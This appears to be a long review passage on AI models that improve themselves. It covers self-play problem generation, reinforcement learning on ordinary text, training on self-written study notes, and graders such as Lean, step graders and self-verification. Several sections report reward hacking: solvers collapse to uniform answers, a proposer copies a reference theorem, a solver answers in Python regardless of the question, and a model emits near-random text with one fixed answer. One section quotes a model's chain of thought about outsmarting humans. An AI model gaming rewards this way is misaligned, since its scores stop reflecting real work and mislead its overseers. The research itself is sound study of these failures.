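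To measure the harm from invalid problems, Li and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,273 of the problems, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. Training on the unrepaired set raised the model's score only from 46.2% to 46.5%, while training on the repaired set raised it to 49.9%.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

R-Zero's answers became less reliable as its problems became harder. Huang and colleagues checked them against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as always right, and found that the most common answer was correct for 79% of the problems in the first round and 63% in the third. But wrong answers can't fully explain the decline in scores. According to checks with a different model, the smallest solver began to get worse when about 71% of its answers were right, while the 4B solver kept improving until fewer than half of its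 answers were right.

In an example from Self-Questioning Language Models, the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver rounded the result of the division down from 3.69 to 3 and answered 235, but the correct value is about 235.7. If most attempts round down the same way, training rewards the wrong answer.

Running code avoids slips like this, but it doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the question. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, taught Qwen3-4B-Base to read "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote short task descriptions and programs to compute the answers. In the first round of one run, the program gave the misread answer on all 431 problems of this type that the researchers could check. Practising on such answers left the rate of correct readings at 3% or lower. When a copy without the misreading wrote the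 programs, the rate rose to between 23% and 58% after three rounds.

Even a correct answer key can have little effect if the solver makes the same mistake almost every time. The researchers also trained the model to count from zero when asked for the k-th smallest number, which it then did in at least 99% of attempts. Their filter kept only problems that the solver got right in one to seven of eight attempts. If the solver has a 1% chance of reading the question correctly, it fails all eight attempts on about 92% of the problems that could correct it, so the filter discards them. In one six-round run, the frequency of this mistake barely changed.

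The interpreter corrected errors about Python itself much more effectively. For example, the base model usually predicted that Python would round 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds it to 54. The base model made this type of error in 61% of answers and a similar error about division in 41%. Practice reduced both rates to between 4% and 19%.

Some corrections introduced new errors. Models that learned to include the limit in "at most" also began to count the next number above it when the limit was missing from the list. In the list 3, 5, 9, two numbers are at most 7, but such a model might answer three. After three rounds, these models counted too many in 18% to 38% of their answers to such questions. Their own practice problems almost never included lists without the limit, so the loop had little chance to expose the mistake.

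### Rewards earned without useful practice

In Language Self-Play, the proposer could lower the solver's score by writing gibberish. Kuba and colleagues discouraged this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. With one of the reward models they tried, the solver then learned to score well by answering most requests in Python, whatever the question. They prevented this kind of breakdown by adding a score for the quality of the whole exchange, given by an unchanged copy of the model.

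A more sophisticated reward can create new shortcuts. The proposer in *CompassPlay* earns more if training on its problem would push the solver's weights in the same direction as training on a reference problem:

reward = cosine of the angle between the two directions

The reward is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In programming, the method used 32 mathematics problems as references and did not show them to the proposer. It beat Absolute Zero's reward by 1.5 points in programming and 2.7 in mathematics, although the mathematics gain is smaller than the typical variation between its three runs. In theorem proving, the proposer could see the reference theorem, and by the 75th round 96% of its usable problems were near-copies of it. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced the copying.

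These loops also don't reliably control what the model writes about. Chen and colleagues had no safeguard to keep the problems safe or relevant. In Absolute Zero, a Llama model wrote in its chain of thought that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues took this as a reason to keep people overseeing such training, though one strange passage is weak evidence about how the model would behave.

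### Filtering problems or redesigning rewards

Most attempts to prevent collapse have changed the reward. In May 2026, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether it matters more which problems enter training in the first place. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote programs and predicted their outputs. The researchers varied three parts of the loop:

- The filter. When on, it admits a problem only if the program runs and gives the same output twice. When off, it admits anything in a readable format.
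- The solver's reward. It depends either on the true output or on agreement, meaning the share of 16 attempts that give the same answer.
- The proposer's reward. It is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the true output or the output that the proposer claimed.

The experiments covered seven combinations in Python, then the same seven in a small invented language with 15 operators, in which every valid program produces one whole number. Before training, the model scored about 14% in Python and 53% in the invented language.

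| Filter | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

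Every filtered run improved, but every unfiltered run in Python collapsed. A solver rewarded for agreement can get the maximum reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong, and the unfiltered Python solvers did this within about 200 steps. Rewarding the solver for predicting the true output also failed, because the proposer wrote programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on how Python displays a number, so the score no longer measured whether the solver understood the program.

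Such programs can't exist in the invented language, where unfiltered runs that rewarded the solver for the true output stayed near their starting score. This result suggests that an accurate reward can at least prevent collapse if every possible problem has a definite answer, although Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward is enough without a filter. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, also overstates the finding when it describes collapse as the default if either the filter or the reward fails, because the filtered runs improved even when the solver's reward measured only agreement. However, the filter itself uses the interpreter, so even these runs depended on a check from outside the model.

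The study's oddest result is what it calls the Grounded Proposer Paradox. In unfiltered Python runs where the solver was rewarded for agreement, giving the proposer access to the true outputs made the solver collapse faster. The suggested explanation is that this proposer wrote clean, well-structured programs, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer. The evidence is thin, because both Python runs ended near zero, and in the invented language the run with the better-informed proposer finished higher, at 38% compared with 18%.

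The filter doesn't have to be perfect. When it let through 5% of the programs that should have failed, accuracy on the type of problem the model had practised fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Accuracy was 65.1% when the filter let through 20% of them, but 0.4% when it let through 40%.

### Repairs

Mishra's repair for repetition, called Prism, keeps a count of recent problems in each of the 128 groups and rewards the proposer for visiting neglected ones:

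reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × e^(−n / average n))

Here n is the count for the problem's group. The multiplier is 6 for a group with no recent problems, about 2.8 for an average group, and close to 1 for a group with five times the average. The difficulty score is zero for problems that are too easy or too hard, so they get no reward even if their group is rare. Prism's problems covered 107 groups, and it averaged 52.5% over seven mathematics tests, compared with 49.9% for R-Zero. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as a fresh rerun, but all seven match the published ones to two decimal places, so the two methods may not have been tested under identical conditions. Prism also needs outside data, because it derives its groups from about 12,500 human-written problems.

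R-Quest, the repair in *Questioning the Questions*, deals with both invalid and repeated problems. Before self-play, the solver learns to label flawed problems as invalid, using examples marked by a stronger model. The proposer then loses reward if most of the solver's attempts reject its problem. An unchanged copy of the base model also compares each problem with eight others and rejects it if any is of the same type. If a fraction f of the batch is of that type, the chance of passing is about

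(1 − f)⁸

or 43% when f is 10% and 6% when f is 30%. After ten rounds, R-Quest was 5.8 points above the base model, while R-Zero had fallen 11.6 points below it.

Other fixes take the content of the problems from outside the model. In SPICE, which Mishra uses for comparison, the model writes questions from passages in retrieved documents. SPICE had the highest score in the comparison on AIME 2025, 19.1% against R-Zero's 9.6%, but on the other six tests it was close to R-Zero or slightly below. Documents give the model new subject matter, but they don't guarantee that it will understand a passage or write a sensible question about it.

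*Evolve on Graph* (2026) starts from a network of recorded facts. The proposer turns a chain of facts into a question that names only the starting points, and the solver has to recover the hidden links. The answer comes from the network, so the proposer can't get it wrong but could still word the question badly. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes a planning problem in words, together with a mathematical version and code to solve it. Running the code avoids calculation errors but can't show whether the code matches the description. *J-Zero* (2026) tries to extend self-play to tasks without checkable answers by training a judge alongside the proposer and solver.

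### How far the loops have run

Absolute Zero's 7B and 14B models were still improving after 200 training steps on tasks like those they trained on, while the 3B model had levelled off. In a longer run of a filtered loop by Pu and colleagues, the model improved quickly for about 160 steps and more slowly until step 440, then stopped improving. By the late stages of a similar filtered run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's problems were entering training, and most of the rest were too easy or too hard.

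R-Quest reached 51.6% within five rounds and its best score, 51.9%, in the tenth and last. Li and colleagues present this as sustained improvement, but the last five rounds added only 0.3 points. Avoiding collapse is still a real achievement, since R-Zero was far below its starting point by the tenth round.

None of these loops comes close to AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of improvement. The rules of Go determine the winner just as reliably when the players are superhuman, but a majority vote becomes less reliable as mathematics problems get harder. A language model that gets better at solving problems also doesn't necessarily get better at writing them, and may learn to write many versions of the same problem.

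These experiments used small models and short runs, so they don't show how far a much larger loop could go. The agent-built programming tasks that DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash come from a less closed system, since they start from real software projects.

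## Experiments in which models think while they study a text

Self-play loops tend to fail when nothing outside the model can check an answer. Ordinary text provides such a check because the next words are already on the page. A model can stop partway through a sentence, think about what might follow, and then see whether the thought improved its prediction. Aschenbrenner's student, who works slowly through a textbook, also remembers the material afterwards. Researchers have mostly studied prediction and memory separately. Some reward thoughts that improve a model's predictions, while others train a model on notes about a text and then test it without the text.

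### Pausing in mid-sentence

Six months before o1, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, extended the STaR method from sets of questions to ordinary web pages. Their model, Mistral 7B, goes through three steps at every token of a page:

1. It writes several short thoughts about what might come next.
2. A small added network blends the prediction made after each thought with the prediction made without it.
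3. Training makes a thought more likely if it improved the prediction of the next few words more than the other thoughts did.

The reward for a thought is

reward = log P(next words | text, this thought) − log(average of that probability over all the thoughts)

One of the pages says that magnesium nitride "can be formed by heating the metal". After "can be", the model wrote a thought that began to set out the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen. That put magnesium at the start of the process, which made "heating the metal" easier to predict. If the true words had a probability of 6% after this thought and 2% after a second one (both figures are invented), the average would be 4%, and the rewards would be log 1.5, or about +0.41, and log 0.5, or about −0.69. Zelikman and colleagues ignored negative rewards because training was more stable without them, so only the first thought would have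 had any effect.

Thinking hardly improved the average prediction, because most tokens don't need it, such as the "ing" that completes "the person is run-". It helped mainly with difficult tokens, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. The model also got better at answering questions it had not trained on. Its score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. It was still writing hidden thoughts during these tests, so the gains show that it had learned to think usefully, not that it remembered more of what it had read.

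Writing thoughts at every token takes a great deal of compute. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) therefore trains the model in stages to predict text without them, and uses RL in the last stage to return it to ordinary next-token prediction.

### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong et al., 2025) applied GRPO to the same idea. The model writes a chain of thought, then guesses the next token, and receives a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 otherwise. The text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions, and a small model picked out the tokens that were hard to guess.

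Despite the method's name, training started with a 14B Qwen model that had been distilled from R1 and could already reason at length. On the hardest tokens, this model guessed correctly 20.4% of the time without thinking but only 1.4% when it had to think first. RL raised its accuracy with thinking to 23.8%, so most of the improvement only recovered the accuracy that thinking had initially lost. The trained model also gained about two points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and five points on a set of 200 questions with checkable answers.

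Ordinary next-token training on the same text cut the score on those 200 questions from 51.2% to 10.7%. This drop may mainly show how easily such training damages a distilled model's reasoning, so the comparison may overstate the large advantage of thinking while studying the text.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method from NVIDIA, started with base models and replaced the right-or-wrong score with a graded one:

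reward = log P(next token | text, thought) − log P(next token | text)

The second probability comes from a slightly older, averaged copy of the model, which predicts the token without thinking. If a thought raises the probability of the true token from 10% to 30%, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the reward is about −0.7. A thought can therefore earn a positive reward even if the model's best guess is still wrong. With equal compute, a 1.7B model averaged 42.9% on mathematics and science tests after RLP and 35.7% after Dong and colleagues' method.

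RLP also did better than ordinary training, even when the ordinary training used far more text. After RLP on 170 million tokens, the small model averaged 43.4%. Ordinary training on the same text gave 35.0%, and ordinary training on 6 billion tokens, which took about as much computing as RLP, gave 38.0%.

The lead from RLP shrank with later training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that these gains "compound". A 12B model averaged 61.3% after RLP, compared with 42.8% without it. After both versions had gone through the same imitation and RL stages, the scores were 68.1% and 65.3%. Later training evidently produces much of the same improvement as RLP, and part of the early lead may come from learning how to present an answer.

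RLP updates the weights only through the thoughts and doesn't train the model to reproduce the text. It therefore provides evidence about how models learn to deliberate, but not about whether deliberation helps them learn from a text.

Training still takes a lot of computation per predicted token. In RLP, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, or as many as 32,768 tokens, to practise predicting one token, and the researchers chose only one token from each document. In an example from *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025), a model trained by Dong and colleagues' method went back and forth for 1,376 tokens before wrongly guessing "same", while the paper's own model found the right word, "probability", in 165 tokens. One example chosen by a competitor proves little, however. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model reasons about the next segment of text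 instead of a single token. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) first trains a model to imitate text with a teacher's thoughts inserted, then uses RL to improve the model's own thoughts.

### Reconstructing what the author left out

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a text as the compressed result of its author's thinking and try to recover the missing parts. They had GPT-4o-mini write out this thinking for each passage of about eight sentences. For example, one web page about a statistical method says readers must first subtract the average from their data, but doesn't explain why. The thought GPT-4o-mini wrote explains that the measured spread would otherwise partly reflect the average. The researchers then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1B model, on the thoughts and passages together.

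Every version of TinyLlama had a budget of 8 billion training tokens. All but one drew on the same 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages:

| Training material | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The same pages, about 16 times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages throughout | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with reconstructed thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

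Training on reconstructed thoughts helped more than training on 16 times as much original text. This comparison leaves out the computation GPT-4o-mini used to write them, and some of the gain must be distillation from a much stronger model. Distillation can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases. When Ruan and colleagues trained on the same thoughts without pairing them with the passages they explained, the GSM8K score fell from 33.6% to 20.2%.

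They then had TinyLlama write its own thoughts, after a short introduction to GPT-4o-mini's. It wrote four for each passage, and the software picked one at random, with the odds weighted by

weight = P(thought and passage) / P(thought | passage)

where both probabilities also depend on the preceding text. The weight favors thoughts that make the passage more predictable and that the model might have had before seeing it. In each round, a fresh copy of TinyLlama trained on the same pages with the latest thoughts. MATH scores rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the researchers fine-tuned the models before testing them. GSM8K scores levelled off after the second. The pages never changed, so the gains between rounds came from better thoughts, and no answer key was involved.

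Others have since tried similar methods on more data. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) added written reasoning to existing text and reports consistent gains across model sizes, with up to 100 billion training tokens. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) inserts thoughts averaging 424 tokens at several points in each document. Models trained this way predicted new documents better than models trained on paraphrases, an improvement that Ruan and colleagues had looked for but not found. The paper warns that this method has a greater risk of distillation from the model that writes the thoughts.

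### Notes that teach facts

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model remembered particular texts, which none of the experiments above did. It used 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in total. Its method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write about how each pair and many groups of three are related. A list of 30 items has 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so even a short document can produce a lot of varied material. EntiGraph generated 455 million tokens, or 350 for every token of the original.

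Yang and colleagues use an example to explain how rewriting a text could teach a model more than the text itself. If one passage connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model that trains on both may learn those two connections without connecting A with C. The notes include that third connection explicitly. In the paper's mathematical model of the process, accuracy levels off once the notes cover everything that a reader could deduce from the original.

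GPT-4 might also have added some of its own knowledge to the notes, but most of what the 8B Llama model gained from training on them probably came from the documents. GPT-4 answered only 51.3% of the test questions correctly without the documents, while the Llama model answered 56.2% after training on the notes.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta in which the model decides how to study. It proposes strategies for a particular document, such as putting events on a timeline, quizzing itself or drawing an analogy, and then applies each one separately. An 8B Llama model trained on the results scored 63.3% on obscure facts from Wikipedia, compared with 47.9% for training on generated questions and answers and 25.7% for paraphrases. The generated questions covered more of the test answers, so Lin and colleagues attribute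 the higher score to the greater variety of the study material.

Using a stronger model to write the notes did not help. In a version where the model knew what kind of test to expect, the 8B model scored 66.3% after training on notes from an 8B model and 62.3% after training on notes from a 70B model. This is good evidence that studying can work without distillation from a better model.

### Rewarding notes for what they teach

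Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used RL to improve the notes themselves. Their method, SEAL, works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several sets of notes, mostly lists of implications.
2. For each set, a copy of the model trains on the notes.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains to write notes like those that produced the best score.

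Before RL, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.7% after training on the passage and its own notes. Two rounds of RL raised this to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it scored with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. RL helped less when the model studied 200 passages at once, raising the score from 41.0% to 43.8%.

The next table compares studying with rereading. The last column gives the score of the untrained model when it could consult the text.

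| Method and material | Before | After rereading | After studying | With the text available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntiGraph, articles and books | 39.5% | Below 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Active Reading, Wikipedia | 7.4% | 15.9% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Active Reading, company filings | 6.0% | 10.5% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| SEAL, one passage | 32.7% | 33.5% | 47.0% | – |
| SEAL, 200 passages | 32.7% | 32.2% | 43.8% | – |

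Rereading helped little and sometimes did harm. More rereading would probably not have closed the gap, because Yang and colleagues had already tuned the number of repetitions. The advantage of studying is therefore at least as clear for these models as for people. But on the company filings, where many questions require reasoning about figures, studying still fell well short of having the text available. When both models could use a search system to find the relevant passages, the one trained on EntiGraph's notes scored 62.6%, about two points more than the untrained one.

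### Forgetting and cost

Models can forget earlier material as they study new material. When Zweiger and colleagues had a model study one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. The usual remedy is to mix in ordinary pretraining text. Yang and colleagues drew about 10% of their training batches from such text, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026).

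Lin and colleagues had to change their training settings to extend Active Reading to all of Wikipedia. With the original settings, adding 16 times as many articles badly reduced the model's recall of the first set. A much higher learning rate and a large share of ordinary text restored that recall even though the model spent no more steps on the first set, and the researchers don't know why.

Their final model, WikiExpert, trained on 8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as Llama 3 originally trained on. Half were study material and half were ordinary text. This training raised the 8B model's score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from 7.3% to 23.5%, while a Llama model 50 times its size scored 17.1%. On two sets of more common questions, its scores rose by only two to four points.

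EntiGraph's training run took about 41 hours on eight specialized chips, not counting the work of writing 455 million tokens of notes. SEAL is slow because grading one set of notes means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five sets of notes per passage would take four to six hours if the sets were graded one after another. SEAL also needs questions about every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these itself, but that would bring back the problems of self-play.

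### Whether the learning itself is deliberate

In all these methods, an automatic rule still turns each training example into a change in the weights. *Against RL*, an essay from Elicit, which makes AI research tools, argues that training therefore remains a System 1 process even when answering has become System 2. As a result, it argues, models learn little from each example and are prone to reward hacking.

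The essay gives the example of its author launching a product feature that few people use. The author can ask whether the idea, the design or the software's speed was at fault, use earlier user tests to rule out some causes, and plan the next launch differently. The author can learn a lot from this one failure, including which conclusions not to draw. RL would just make the choices that preceded the failure less likely, whether or not they caused it.

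Elicit concedes that RL "has many wins left" and suggests that AlphaZero's updates, which condense many simulated games, may be halfway to System 2. It doesn't have a worked-out alternative, but it suggests that the system around a model could do the learning while the weights stay fixed, because a model can't easily reason about changes to its own weights when nobody can read them.

The experiments with notes partly answer this objection, because what the model thinks about a text determines what it trains on. In a test of SEAL on visual puzzles, the model also chose settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. RL raised the share of its choices that led to a correct solution from 20% to 72.5%, but the test used only eight puzzles, selected for being solvable. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a model could in principle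 write any program for updating itself, but that both SEAL and the paper's own experiments let it choose only training data and settings.

Training on notes seems roughly similar to how people remember what they read, since they think about a page and their brains store the memory automatically. But Elicit is asking for more than good notes. A person can decide that a conclusion doesn't follow and refuse to learn it. SEAL drops bad notes only because they lead to lower scores, and Active Reading has no such check.

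These tests also don't settle the Skeptic's objection that a model would not see the night sky differently after reading Copernicus once. Listing the implications of a passage is a step toward such a change, but most of the questions were about the passage itself.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, uses the same weakness to criticize how AI companies spend their money. They pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that building in these skills is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. One of his examples is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do this, but would then have to train it again for every laboratory's slides and for the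 next small task.

Patel considers two replies. The first is that RL may produce an AI researcher good enough to solve the problem of learning. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for decades without success. The second is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs depend on skills specific to one company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a response to an earlier essay, makes the related point that, in his experience, once he works out how to get AI to do something, the problem stays solved.

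The second reply is stronger than Patel allows, because a skill can be worth training into a model even if the model could eventually learn it alone. Companies also train new employees who are able to learn. As Elicit suggests, a model that can keep and consult notes may not need to change its weights to pick up a company's habits. In the experiments above, having the text available worked at least as well as studying it.

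RL could teach a model how to learn, a possibility Patel also leaves out when he presents a choice between built-in skills and learning on the job. SEAL did this on a small scale by rewarding a model for writing notes that taught it well, though the model still forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones. Patel expected companies to release early forms of continual learning in 2026 and thought matching people at it could take another five to ten years.

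## Experiments on grading: proof checkers, rubrics and models that judge themselves

All these forms of practice need a way to score the model's work. Absolute Zero used a Python interpreter, SEAL used questions about each passage, and R1-Zero used answer keys and test cases. Patel's Skeptic expected trouble where such checks are unavailable, because novel reasoning has no equivalent of winning a game. Researchers have since trained models with graders ranging from software that accepts only valid proofs to language models that mark an answer against a checklist.

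### Proofs that software can check

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof has the most reliable of these graders. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every logical step, so a convincing mistake earns nothing. A Lean proof is a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes the list of goals that remain to be proved. One tactic might split the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the training:

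1. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many versions of each, about 80 million in total.
2. A network with 3 billion weights went through pretraining on code and mathematics, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs.
3. In the RL stage, the network suggested tactics and estimated how much of the proof remained. A tree search used both to explore possible proofs, and Lean carried out each tactic or rejected it.
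4. Training made the network more likely to suggest tactics that had led to complete proofs, and the cycle repeated.

AlphaProof tried to prove some statements and disprove others, so even a bad translation could be useful practice. If a translation error made a true statement false, AlphaProof could learn by disproving it. R-Zero had no such protection against its flawed problems.

Each tactic lowered the score by one point, which favored short proofs. When a goal split into several, only the longest branch counted. Two goals that needed four tactics each therefore lowered the score by 4 points, while goals that needed one and seven lowered it by 7, even though both proofs had eight tactics after the split. This encouraged the network to divide problems evenly.

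DeepSeek had given up on tree search for R1-Zero, partly because text has too many possible continuations. AlphaProof's search had an advantage because Lean immediately rejected invalid steps and reported exactly what remained to be proved. As in Hex, training also made the search more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with only 300 search simulations per problem, while early versions could not reach that level even with far more simulations.

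### Practising on variants of a hard problem

When search failed, AlphaProof could practise on the problem itself. A generator wrote a large number of variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and the network went through RL on them before trying the original again. The table gives the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing, measured in time on one of Google's TPU chips:

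| Method | Computing per problem | Past IMO problems | Undergraduate Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants | 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants | 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row used 1,000 times as much computing as the 12-hour search, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain a longer search would have achieved without practice. Still, this method is one of the closest parallels to Aschenbrenner's student, who gets stuck, works on related problems and returns having learned from them. The difficulty of a particular problem determines what the network practises, and the practice changes its weights.

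DeepMind tested an earlier version of AlphaProof on the 2024 IMO. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then proved three of the five problems, after two to three days of practice for each. One was the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved. Another system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

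Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Even with practice on variants, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of past IMO problems in that subject, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra. Lean checks proofs equally well in all three subjects, so a perfect grader does not guarantee equal progress across them.

Lean also can't tell whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. For example, it treats 3 − 5 as 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation can make a false claim provable. A proof checker can't reward an idea for being interesting or beautiful either. Hubert and colleagues write that research mathematics involves building new theories, and that giving AI a sense of which ideas have these qualities remains an open question.

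### Grading each step

Most reasoning is in ordinary language, where no software can check every step. A learned grader can try. In the best-known early experiment, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A model based on GPT-4 learned to predict the labels. Its score for a whole solution is the probability that every step is correct:

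score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n

If a solution has 20 steps and the grader gives each a 0.98 probability of being correct, the score is the product of those probabilities, about 0.67. If the grader gives one step 0.05 instead, the score falls to about 0.03, and that step's low probability shows where the suspected mistake is.

The researchers used this step grader to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, and its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. A grader trained only on final answers did worse, and the gap widened as the number of solutions grew. Because the two graders had been trained on different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, with the large step grader supplying the labels in place of people. Training on step labels gave better results with every amount of data. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics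 exams, the large step grader's choices were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the answer-based grader and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use RL to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment shows that a step grader is good at choosing among solutions, but not that it would remain accurate if a model were trained to get high scores from it. Guo and colleagues avoided learned graders for R1-Zero partly because of this risk and partly because retraining a grader to keep it accurate would have required a lot of computing and complicated the process.

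Later papers describe the same weakness. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that step graders can make learning more efficient, but that models trained directly on their scores may exploit the graders' consistent flaws. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with programs that check whether each step produces the right type of output. These checks are harder to fool, but a step can pass them and still be a bad idea. The paper also notes that when an AI agent carries out a task, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct until the outcome is known.

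### A proof grader with its own grader

DeepSeek returned to learned graders in November 2025, when Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to write and judge proofs in ordinary language. They had found that models rewarded only for right final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then accepted them as valid, so they set out to teach judging separately. Their finding counts against the Believer's assumption that models are naturally better at judging reasoning than at producing it.

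Mathematicians first scored sample proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. A verifier model then learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score, with the reward

score reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert's score|

If a proof deserved 0.5, the verifier could still earn the full reward by predicting 0.5 and listing a nonexistent fault to justify that score. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented fault could reduce the verifier's reward to zero. The meta-verifier's average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's score predictions remained as accurate as before. Because the ratings came from the meta-verifier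 itself, they are weaker evidence of quality than ratings from mathematicians would be.

The proof-writing model learned to assess its own work as well. After each proof it wrote an analysis and gave itself a score, and its reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − proof score|) × analysis quality

The verifier supplied the proof score. With a perfect rating for the quality of the analysis, these are the possible rewards in six cases:

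| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The model always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, and a higher one still for repairing it. SCoRe rewarded a model for fixing its first answer when told to try again. Here the model also has to recognize when a proof needs more work.

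As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each proof and had the meta-verifier confirm any faults. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding an error, 16 independent analyses have a 97% chance of finding it at least once, but repetition doesn't help with the kinds of error that the verifier never notices. Proofs labeled this way were then used to train the verifier, and in the last two rounds of training the process replaced human labeling entirely.

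For competition problems, the model started with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. On the problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. This is strong evidence that a learned grader can support RL on work that has no answer key, at least in a subject where experts largely agree on what counts as a mistake.

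### Majority vote as the answer key

A cheaper method needs no experts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (May 2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each problem 32 times and rewarded the attempts that gave the most common answer. R-Zero later used the same rule, but people wrote the problems in this earlier experiment, so it isolates the effect of the grader.

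As with R-Zero, the method can help only while the model's most common answers are mostly right. At first they were right often enough for the model's average score to roughly double on three sets of competition problems it had not practised. When the practice problems came from the MATH dataset or older AIME exams, its best scores matched those of a model trained with the true answers. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, scores initially rose about as fast as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. At its peak, the model reached about 75% of the final performance of the model trained with true answers, which kept improving.

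The training reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Because its attempts all agreed with each other, they earned the maximum reward.

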